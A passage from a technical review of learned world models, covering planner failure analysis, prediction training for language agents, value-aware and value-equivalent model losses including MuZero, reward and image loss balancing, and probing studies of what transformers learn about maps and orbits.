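where $\hat J$ is its return in the model and $J$ its return in reality. If a policy trained in the model succeeds 90% of the time there and 50% of the time on the robot, the gap is 40 percentage points. A test with fixed policies can miss this problem completely, because optimisation may lead a policy into situations that none of the fixed policies reached. The count comes from the metrics that Yu and colleagues recorded in their tables, not from a full audit of every paper, but such a complete absence is unlikely to be a counting error.

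### Tracing a failure to its source

Even a closed-loop test doesn't show why an agent failed. The planner may never have tried a good plan, the model may have predicted the wrong outcome, or the scoring rule may have scored a good outcome too low. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using tasks with a known sequence of actions that works.

Planners using DINO-WM and JEPA-WM choose the plan whose predicted outcome looks most like an image of the goal. When a planner failed, one study scored the known solution in the same way. If the solution scored better than every plan the planner had tried, the planner would have chosen it had the search found it. On PushT, this was the case in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. A better search alone might have fixed these failures.

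On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never scored better than the plans the planner had tried. When the researchers applied the scoring rule to images of what really happened, it ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time. With the predicted outcomes, it did so 54% of the time, little better than chance, so the problem was the predictions rather than the scoring rule.

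On Metaworld, the robot did better without the model's choices. For each new task, Jia and colleagues retrieved action sequences from demonstrations with similar start and end positions. Executing the average of the closest sequences solved 127 of 168 tasks, whereas letting the model choose among the retrieved sequences solved at most 87.

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied Cosmos Policy, a model that generates an action and a picture of its result together. They sampled 16 candidate actions in each of 48 RoboCasa situations and ran them all in the simulator. Choosing a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, while always choosing the best one would have succeeded 79.2% of the time.

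In separate closed-loop tests, the researchers sampled four candidates at each decision and used 17 scores to choose among them. The scores included image quality, physical plausibility, apparent progress on the task and the model's own estimate of value. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% when the model generated only one candidate.

Choosing by score could improve little on choosing at random, though, because in 42 of the 48 situations the 16 candidates either all succeeded or all failed. With four candidates, a perfect choice would have beaten a random one by only 3.6 points. Two of the scores were also the same for all candidates in most decisions. Where the candidates differed, Yuan and colleagues couldn't always tell whether the picture didn't show the difference or the score missed it, so either the model or the metric could be at fault.

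Most of this evidence from video concerns metrics, search or predictions in particular situations, and does little to show whether lowering the training loss helps. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses validation loss to compare video models but doesn't treat it as a substitute for closed-loop success. The experiment with growing datasets in *World-in-World* comes closer to testing the objective, and more training on the same objective improved success in that experiment.

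### Training language agents to predict

Language agents provide a more direct test, because researchers can change what the model learns to predict and keep the rest of the training the same. Several recent methods train a language model to predict what it will observe after an action, in the hope that it will then act better. The same network later chooses the actions, without necessarily simulating any plans.

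Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined whether the benefit comes from learning accurate predictions in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* Their main environment was ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

In training, the model reads the history, the current observation and an action, reasons about the effect, and predicts the next observation. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to a target text, and 0 otherwise. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Che and colleagues compared three versions of this reward:

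- With *true targets*, the target is the observation that really followed.
- With *mismatched targets*, it is a real observation from a different moment in the data.
- With *coin-flip rewards*, there is no target, and each answer earns 0 or 1 at random.

Another language model then judged the accuracy of the predictions on 1,200 new transitions. The researchers measured success by having each agent attempt every task 64 times. In one version of the test, the prompt lists the actions available at each step, while in the other the agent has to write a valid action itself. All figures in the table are percentages.

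| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success per attempt, with list | Tasks solved within 64 attempts, with list | Success per attempt, no list | Tasks solved within 64 attempts, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| True targets | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 | 52.92 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 | 70.80 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 |

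With the list, training on true targets more than tripled the success rate. Training on mismatched targets produced 89% of that gain, even though it made the predictions much worse than they had been before training, and training on coin flips produced 73%. Comparing only the results before and after training on true targets would therefore have made better predictions look like the cause of the gain.

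Without the list, the agent trained on true targets did worst of the three. It failed to carry out a valid action in 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the agent trained on mismatched targets. Knowing what an action would do evidently didn't help the agent write one the game would accept.

The three kinds of training changed the agent's behaviour in similar ways. Before training, 63% of its steps failed even with the list, and about a quarter were part of a repeated cycle. After any of the three, fewer than 20% failed and fewer than 4% were repetitions. The trained agents also weighed alternative actions more often. Che and colleagues don't establish why random rewards have these effects, but much of the improvement seems to come from correcting basic faults that have little to do with predicting the game.

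A comparison at 710 fixed decision points supports this. The model trained on true targets favoured the real next observation far more strongly than the model trained on mismatched targets, but the two chose similar actions after reasoning about what to do.

With the list, correct targets gave the highest success per attempt, 2.75 points above mismatched targets and about 7 points above coin flips. Their advantage over mismatched targets disappeared once each agent had eight attempts at a task. Accurate predictions thus seem to have made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without helping it solve new ones.

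The content of the reward also mattered more than the comparison with mismatched targets suggests. Che and colleagues repeated the training but shuffled the scores among the eight answers to each prompt. Shuffling lowered success per attempt from 37.30% to 28.43% with true targets and from 34.55% to 31.72% with mismatched targets. In the mismatched case, success fell even though prediction accuracy rose from 27.25% to 49.58%. So the model learned something useful even from wrong targets, possibly because real observations from other moments still show what the game usually reports, including which objects and places exist.

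The result was similar when the model learned by imitating a copy of itself that could see the target, rather than from rewards. With the list, the model succeeded in 29.29% of attempts after training on true targets and 26.69% after training on mismatched ones. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, true targets raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72%, while mismatched targets lowered it to 10%. But the success rate stayed below 2% with every kind of training, so we can't learn much from that game about the value of accurate predictions.

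Che and colleagues also tried coin-flip rewards on VisualWebArena, where an agent uses websites through screenshots. The number of tasks solved within 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80 out of 201. This shows that extra training can help even without information about the environment. We can't tell how much that information would have added, because they didn't train an agent on true observations there.

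The audit is good evidence that a gain after prediction training needn't come from better prediction. It is weaker evidence about how much accurate prediction helps agents in general. The uncertainty ranges account for differences between tasks but not between training runs, so a gap of 2.75 points could be partly due to chance in training. Che and colleagues themselves cite a Rubik's Cube study in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

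All the text-game experiments also use the same 7-billion-parameter model, which was a weak agent to begin with. A stronger agent that rarely repeats itself or attempts invalid actions would have less to gain from extra training of any kind, so accurate predictions might account for more of its improvement.

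## Does training the model for the task remove the mismatch?

Training a model for its task, rather than only to predict, often improves control when the model is too small to capture everything or when the observations contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the model already predicts well, and models that learn only from rewards and values often learn slowly or badly.

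Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose a remedy. The most common approach is to train the model to give accurate values, but the simplest is to change how much each transition counts.

### Weighting transitions near the best path

Lambert and colleagues tried this on the cart-pole. They sampled 25 million transitions from the whole space of states and actions and measured the distance $d$ from each to the nearest of 200 points on an expert run. They then trained the model as usual, but multiplied the loss on each transition by a weight proportional to $e^{-d}$. A transition at distance 2 therefore counts about 14% as much as one on the expert run.

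The training sets ranged from 10 to 2,500 transitions. The weighting raised the reward when data were scarce, but the results became more variable with more data. Training only on transitions very close to the path made control worse, because the planner's random search moves the cart off the path and into states the model has not learned.

The method is impractical for an agent still looking for the best path, and an agent that already knew that path would have much less need for a model.

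### Measuring errors by their effect on value

An agent that can estimate values doesn't need the best path to judge which errors matter. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed a loss based on this idea in 2017. It follows from the formula for an action's value $Q$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent with a model replaces the real next states $s'$ with predicted ones, $\hat s'$. If it knows the reward, its error is

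$$\hat Q(s,a) - Q(s,a) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'}[V(\hat s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\right)$$

The *value-aware loss* drops the constant $\gamma$, squares the difference in brackets, and averages it over the recorded states and actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'}[V(\hat s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\right)^2\right]$$

When this loss is zero, the agent gets the same value update from the model as from the real environment.

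Suppose a robot is driving along a ledge. Around its next position, value rises by 100 points for every metre farther from the ledge and by 2 points for every metre forward. One model misplaces the robot by 10 centimetres sideways, and another by 10 centimetres forwards. Both have a squared position error of 0.01 square metres. But the sideways error changes the value by 10 points and the forward error changes it by 0.2, so their value-aware losses, which are the squares of these changes, are 100 and 0.04.

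### When the value function is wrong

The loss depends on $V$, which the agent can't know accurately until it has largely solved the task. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) call this a catch-22 on the project page for *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The 2017 version of the loss used the worst case over a set of possible value functions, which is difficult to compute when the set consists of neural networks. In 2018, Farahmand instead used the agent's current estimate of $V$ and updated it as the agent learned.

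Early in training, that estimate can be meaningless in places where the agent has no data. Suppose the robot's real next position is worth 60, and the value network happens to give 60 to a point in mid-air beyond the ledge. A model that predicts the mid-air point has zero loss. If the next update lowers the network's estimate for that point to −40, the value error rises from 0 to 100.

Voelcker and colleagues saw this kind of failure on a task where an agent swings up and balances a pendulum. They saved a series of value functions from a model-free agent as it learned, then trained models on them, moving to the next one every 1,000 training steps. A small neural network trained with the value-aware loss found a solution for the first value function and then quickly diverged. It had settled on predicting states the pendulum cannot reach. A linear model, which is less flexible, remained stable.

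Their remedy, VaGraM, uses the slope of the value function at the next state that really occurred. The agent has trained its value function on those states, so the estimate there is more trustworthy. For a small prediction error, the change in value is roughly the error in each state variable times the slope in that direction, added together. Squaring this total would let errors cancel. A prediction that puts the robot 10 centimetres too far from the ledge and 5 metres too far back would have no loss, because the value rises by 10 points and falls by 10. VaGraM therefore squares each part before adding:

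$$\sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s'_i)\right)^2 \left(\hat s'_{ij} - s'_{ij}\right)^2$$

The index $i$ runs over the recorded transitions and $j$ over the state variables. The misplaced robot now has a loss of 200. The formula is a squared error with a weight on each variable, so unless a slope is exactly zero, the loss for each transition is lowest when the model predicts the next state that occurred.

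Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using MBPO, an agent that trains its policy on data generated by its model. They changed only the model's loss. When the model had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, VaGraM and likelihood training did equally well. When it had two layers of 64, the agent whose model was trained by likelihood couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly, while the agent using VaGraM performed almost as well as before.

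Voelcker and colleagues then gave the full-size model extra state variables that changed in complicated ways but had no effect on the robot or the reward. Five of these distractors did little harm to either agent. With 15, VaGraM still kept the robot up and moved it forward somewhat, while the agent whose model was trained by likelihood did no better than a random policy. With 20, both failed. The researchers think the value function could no longer separate relevant from irrelevant variables with the available data.

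These experiments are good evidence that a small model can waste capacity on irrelevant detail and that a different loss can prevent this. They also suggest that the problem is minor on the ordinary Hopper task, where a full-size network gained nothing. The failure with 20 distractors shows a limit of this solution, because a value-based loss can focus the model on relevant details only after the agent has learned what affects value.

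### Value equivalence and MuZero

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact definition of when one model is as good as another for estimating values. Take a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state. One step of value estimation gives

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a,s'}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\right]$$

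where $\pi$ picks the action $a$ and the model supplies the reward and the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be completely wrong about what will happen. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, a model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, gives the correct update. Its likelihood is the worst possible, because it gives zero probability to both real outcomes. Requiring correct updates for more policies or functions can rule out some of these substitutes, until only the true model remains.

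Grimm and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. They also compared maximum likelihood with training for value equivalence on small tasks, including cart-pole and moving between four rooms, using models with restricted capacity. Training for value equivalence led to better policies throughout, especially when capacity was most restricted. Some of these tests used the true value functions of random policies, which an agent wouldn't normally have, but on cart-pole the training also worked with randomly generated neural networks instead.

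MuZero applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train it on recorded games. The model encodes the observations up to some moment $t$ and then rolls forward for $K = 5$ steps, using the actions that the player really took. After each step $k$ it predicts a reward $r^k$, a value $v^k$ and a policy $p^k$, and the loss is

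$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The target $u$ is the observed reward. The target $z$ is the final result in a board game, or in Atari the next several rewards plus an estimate of the later ones. The target $\pi$ is the probability of each move according to MuZero's search. The last term keeps the network's weights small. No term compares a predicted state or image with a real one. Grimm and colleagues interpret the loss as an approximate form of value equivalence, because the model only has to correctly predict the quantities needed for planning after a given sequence of actions.

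MuZero matched AlphaZero, which is given the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent. A model can evidently support excellent control without learning to predict observations. But Schrittwieser and colleagues didn't train the same system to predict observations, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice of loss contributed.

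### A bias in value-based losses

A value-based loss can favour the wrong model even when the value function is right. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) traces this to models that make random predictions. In practice, an agent can't compute the averages in the value-aware loss exactly, so it often compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one recorded outcome.

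Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. A model with exactly these probabilities will often sample the state that didn't occur, and its average squared error in value is 42. A model that always predicts the state worth 10 has an average squared error of 30. Training therefore favours the overconfident model, which gives the action a value of 10 when its true value is 7.

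The sampled loss has an extra term, the variance of the model's predicted values, so minimizing it favors overconfident models. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from several samples and subtract it. In the example, the correct model's loss falls from 42 to 21, while the overconfident model's stays at 30.

The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic. It can give the correct average by predicting a single latent state with a value of 7, and the paper proves that a suitable deterministic model exists under certain continuity conditions. When the model is random, MuZero's loss also distorts the value function, because it pushes the values of different possible next states closer together. Subtracting the variance doesn't fully correct this, so the paper recommends training the value function separately.

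The correction clearly improved agents with a MuZero-style loss and random predictions on simulated humanoids, but it made less difference on simulated dogs. The loss based only on the current value estimate had diverged on the pendulum, but it was stable with a newer latent architecture. Some of the poor early results with value-based training may therefore be due to how researchers implemented it.

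### One objective for the model and the policy

A value-aware model still has a different objective from the policy. In *Mismatched No More* (2022), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues train both to maximise the same quantity, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real expected return. The policy acts in the model and collects a modified reward at each step:

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r(s,a) + \log\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s' \mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

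Here $r$ must be positive, $p$ is the real probability of the next state, and $q$ is the model's probability. The middle term penalises transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. The agent doesn't know $p$, so it estimates the ratio from the output of a classifier trained to tell real transitions from predicted ones. Changing either the policy or the model to increase the total modified reward raises the guaranteed minimum on the real return.

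In an environment with randomness, the best model for this objective is inaccurate because it weights the probability of each possible course of events by its return. If two courses are equally likely and have returns of 1 and 3, the model should predict the better one 75% of the time. The penalty offsets this optimism, so the bound still holds. In a small grid world, an agent with such a model learned faster than one trained on the true dynamics, apparently because the optimism steered it towards the goal.

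The guarantee requires a perfect classifier, and the full method worked poorly on simulated robots. The penalty discouraged the policy from exploring places where the model was wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the policy's reward, so the model and the policy no longer shared an objective.

This reduced version did about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better on all four manipulation tasks. The two methods differed only in how the model was trained, so the training must account for the gains. But the researchers suggest that their model did better because it predicted complicated contacts more accurately. If so, the result is stronger evidence for the benefit of better prediction than for the benefit of a shared objective. On one manipulation task, they also tried a value-aware loss and a form of likelihood training that gives more weight to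 high-value data, and both performed poorly.

### Choosing without predicting the outcome

An agent can also skip the world model and learn directly which option is better. Lee and colleagues did this for agents that write machine-learning programs, each of which can take hours to run. Their *world reward model*, ForeCritic, takes a task and two programs and estimates the probability that each would get the higher score. It predicts nothing else about the run. They trained it on the real results of 5,000 pairs of programs.

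On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before this training. On pairs where neither program had appeared in the training data, it was right 71.5% of the time. In an earlier study on an overlapping set of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 reasoned about how each program would run before choosing. They were right 61.5% and 58.8% of the time.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the prediction, because only ForeCritic had trained on the results of these runs. A fair test would train two copies of one network on the same runs, one to predict the logs and the other to predict the winner. Lee and colleagues prove that a predicted log adds no information beyond what the task and the programs already contain, so the best possible direct choice is at least as good as any choice based on a prediction. But a real network may fall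 well short of that optimum, and reasoning through a prediction may help it use the information it already has.

The researchers also put ForeCritic into three agents and ran each on ten tasks.

| Agent | What ForeCritic replaced | Mean score | Mean time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Test runs during the search | 0.600 → 0.599 | 3,164 → 725 |
| ML-Master | Test runs during the search | 0.616 → 0.609 | 3,711 → 497 |
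| ForeAgent | A language model that judged programs | 0.527 → 0.607 | 4,111 → 884 |

Each agent attempted each task only once, so the differences in score could be due to chance. The time savings are large. A fast selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered all three scores. The experiments show that an agent can choose well without predicting what a program will do, at least when it has thousands of past results to learn from.

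### Balancing rewards and observations

Agents in the Dreamer family train their models to reconstruct images as well as to predict rewards. The image loss has more influence even when both losses have the same weight, because it adds up errors over thousands of numbers, while the reward is a single number. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that the reward loss in DreamerV2 was about a hundredth the size of the image loss.

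Increasing the weight on reward made DreamerV2 learn several robot-arm tasks much faster. To rule out differences in exploration, Ma and colleagues also trained versions on one fixed set of recordings of an arm pulling up a lever. The lever's movement is a small detail in the image, but the task depends on it. In one example, the model with the default weight on reward linked the lever's movement to the arm's and predicted the wrong reward when the arm failed to lift the lever. The model with 100 times that weight did not make this mistake.

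HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. For each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, it learns a number $\sigma_i$ that minimises

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i} + \log(1+\sigma_i)$$

and divides the loss by it. An image loss of 100 and a reward loss of 1 would become about 0.99 and 0.62. On a difficult assembly task, this raised the success rate to over 90%, while DreamerV2 alone learned nothing useful. It made little difference on benchmarks with clean images and prominent objects. VaGraM showed a similar pattern, helping most when there was a lot of irrelevant detail.

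Removing the image loss made DreamerV2 worse and its results erratic. In their 2025 *Nature* paper on DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent states, and they also found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. When the reward and value losses are blocked, the agent still learns to predict rewards and values from the latent states, but it can't adapt those states to the task. Latent states learned for prediction evidently contain most of what the agent needs.

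This doesn't contradict HarmonyDream. Blocking the reward loss will have little effect if that loss already has little influence, and HarmonyDream improved DreamerV3 too. The ablation also doesn't show whether reducing the reconstruction error further would raise the return, because an agent may depend on learning from images and still gain nothing from sharper reconstructions.

### Why observations are hard to replace

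This is likely because rewards carry much less information than observations. An agent that sees images receives thousands of numbers at every step but only one reward, which is often zero. If it earns a reward only for raising the lever and has never raised it, every reward in its data is zero. A model can fit those rewards perfectly by always predicting zero, without learning anything about the lever. The images from the same failed attempts still show how the arm moves and what happens when it touches the lever. Value estimates add little at this stage, because the agent derives them from the same zeros and from its own early guesses.

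The humanoid experiments fit this explanation. The value-aware loss was stable on its own, but Voelcker and colleagues got almost no useful behaviour from it until they added a loss for predicting the next observation's latent state. The reward-only design that did badly in Babaeizadeh and colleagues' image-based tests had the same disadvantage.

MuZero succeeded without learning to predict observations, but its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of experience. Its search also supplied a target policy at every step, a richer signal than reward alone. ForeCritic learned from only 5,000 comparisons, but it started from a 9-billion-parameter language model that had already learned a great deal about programs by predicting text.

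## What kind of model do trained systems end up with?

MuZero plays extremely well with a model that isn't trained to predict observations, but we can't tell from its results what the model has learned. The model might be accurate about everything that affects reward, or only about the situations MuZero usually encounters. The same uncertainty applies to networks trained only to predict, because they can predict familiar sequences well without an accurate model of what produced them.

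### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

MuZero learns its model from games it plays itself. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether this model can also evaluate other policies. They trained 30 agents on the cart-pole, 30 on a lunar lander without randomness and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent at several stages of training.

From a given state, they took a sequence of $h$ actions and compared the real rewards $r$ with the rewards $\hat r$ that the model predicted:

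$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

When MuZero's model was tested on the policy that had produced its training data, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over longer ones, even though no test ran longer than the 5 or 10 steps used in training. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for MuZero's own policy.

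Next, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions on the cart-pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. This might not matter much, since many of those sequences are ones no sensible policy would choose.

A third test therefore used policies worth evaluating, those of the same agent at other stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. On the cart-pole and the lunar lander, early models made large errors in evaluating the later, better policies. These errors limit planning, because a longer search won't find a better policy if the model's estimate of that policy's value is wrong.

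### How the policy prior hides the weakness

MuZero's search rarely exposes these errors. At each point in the search, it tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $z$ is the latent state, $Q$ is the estimated value of the action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. The *policy prior*, $\pi$, is a network's initial estimate of each action's probability, learned from earlier searches. MuZero rescales the value estimates to lie between 0 and 1. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 50% gets a bonus of about 4.4, so the search tries it almost at once. An untried action with a prior of 1% gets a bonus of about 0.09, so the search doesn't try it while another action scores higher. The search therefore mostly tries familiar actions, for which the model is most accurate.

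He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that the search had to rely on the model alone. The search still worked somewhat on the cart-pole, but much worse than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely on the lunar lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning did modestly better than following the prior alone on the cart-pole and the lunar lander, but no better on Breakout. On the cart-pole, the value errors along the simulated paths were also smaller when the prior guided the search.

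This is a harsh test because the rollouts could run for 16 to 128 steps, depending on the environment, while the models had trained on 5 or 10. In normal play, with the value network in place, search did substantially better than the prior alone in all three environments, though we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the value network. The model is evidently useful to the agent that trained it, but a different planner couldn't safely use it as a simulator.

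### Drift in the latent states

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the latent states directly. They used MountainCar, where a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The real state is just the car's position and velocity. MuZero had never trained to predict either, but its latent states recovered most of the layout of the real ones, stretched so that states of similar value lay close together.

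The researchers then traced one successful run through the latent space in two ways. In one, they encoded every real observation. In the other, they encoded only the first observation and had the model predict the later encodings from the same actions. The two paths would coincide if the model predicted its own encodings correctly, but they separated, and the predicted path usually ran through a different region.

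MuZero's loss doesn't require the two paths to coincide, and two different latent states can give the same reward and value. Agents given a real observation only every ten steps still solved MountainCar, although this comes from a single set of runs. An extra loss that pulled the two paths together sped up learning on MountainCar, where reward is rare, but not on the cart-pole. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) notes that training MuZero to reconstruct observations lets it predict future ones without qualitatively changing how it plans. The drift is therefore weaker evidence of a bad model than the errors in predicted reward that He and colleagues found.

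### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

Rewards leave much of the environment undescribed, so a network that learns only to predict might end up with a more complete model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences listing the origin, the destination and then each turn, such as "north" or "southwest". The networks learned to predict the next item and never saw a map. One trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some random variation, and a third on random walks through the streets.

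All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Legal moves are weak evidence, though, as an example in the paper shows. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full, yet it contains no information about the board.

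Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, leave the taxi in the same situation, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. It should accept different continuations after routes that reach different intersections. They also added detours, sometimes replacing the network's turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

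| Training routes | Same place, same continuations (0 to 1) | Different places told apart (0 to 1) | Valid routes, no detours (%) | Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns (%) | Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 100 | 51 |

They also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone couldn't explain the first map's flaws.

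The collapse on detours is a case of distribution shift. Shortest routes never show a taxi recovering from a wrong turn, so a network can predict them almost perfectly without learning what to do after a mistake. An agent that collects data while pursuing a goal produces a similar record.

### Looking inside the taxi network

The random-walk network was better than its map suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined it with *probes*, simple tools that test whether a chosen quantity can be read from a trained network's activations. They found a distinct pattern for each intersection and could use these patterns to identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

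While the network was processing a route, they then replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that leads from the new intersection to the destination. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection, and never without an edit. This shows that the network uses these patterns to choose turns. They also inserted an intersection's pattern and followed it with a turn. For 77% of streets, this activated the pattern for the correct next intersection more than any other.

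The network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its current position. It stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns. Late in a long route, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can replace it. Training gave the network little practice with this, because training routes began about 9 moves from the destination, while test routes began a median of 32 moves away. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under heavy detours from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, so either this repair is incomplete or something else is also wrong.

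The networks trained on efficient routes did not have such a map. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17% in the one trained with variation. The original conclusion therefore seems right for those two networks and too harsh for the third. But the earlier study's probe found the correct intersection in 91% of examples for the shortest-route network. The two studies used different probes and scored them differently, and these choices evidently affect the results a great deal.

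### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a second test, on physics, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. In the simulation, the force on a planet follows Newton's law, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

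If the network had learned this law, it should have needed only a little extra training to predict the force. But its predictions were poor even after the researchers gave it that training. They then searched for the formula that best described its predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

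Results in the same paper suggest that such networks may instead learn to group situations that allow the same next moves. The researchers took networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and retrained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. Training a network only to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. The taxi network also gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. This grouping is partly helpful, because the network's next turn is still legal if it confuses two such intersections.

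In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network ordinary numbers, used simpler orbits, and added noise during training to keep errors from compounding.

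What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, a probe could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe could read the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. The first network resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's explanation of them.

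The result for two positions is less mysterious than it may seem. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions has to compute something very close to the force in order to predict the next one.

The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because a long history helps to average out noise. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore mean choosing the one with less of the underlying mechanism, which could be wrong for a planner. If a spacecraft fires its engine, the ellipse fitted to its past positions no longer applies, while the law of gravity still does. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian kind of model to cope better with unfamiliar cases like this,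 but they didn't test it.

### Present, or in use?

A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. For example, if a robot's camera sees a clock, a probe might be able to read the time from the robot's network even if the time has no effect on what the robot does. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes between the presence and use of information, and counts an intervention that changes the output as evidence of use. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for world models that run forward on their own. An edit to the latent state must start the intended sequence of predictions, not merely change the next one.

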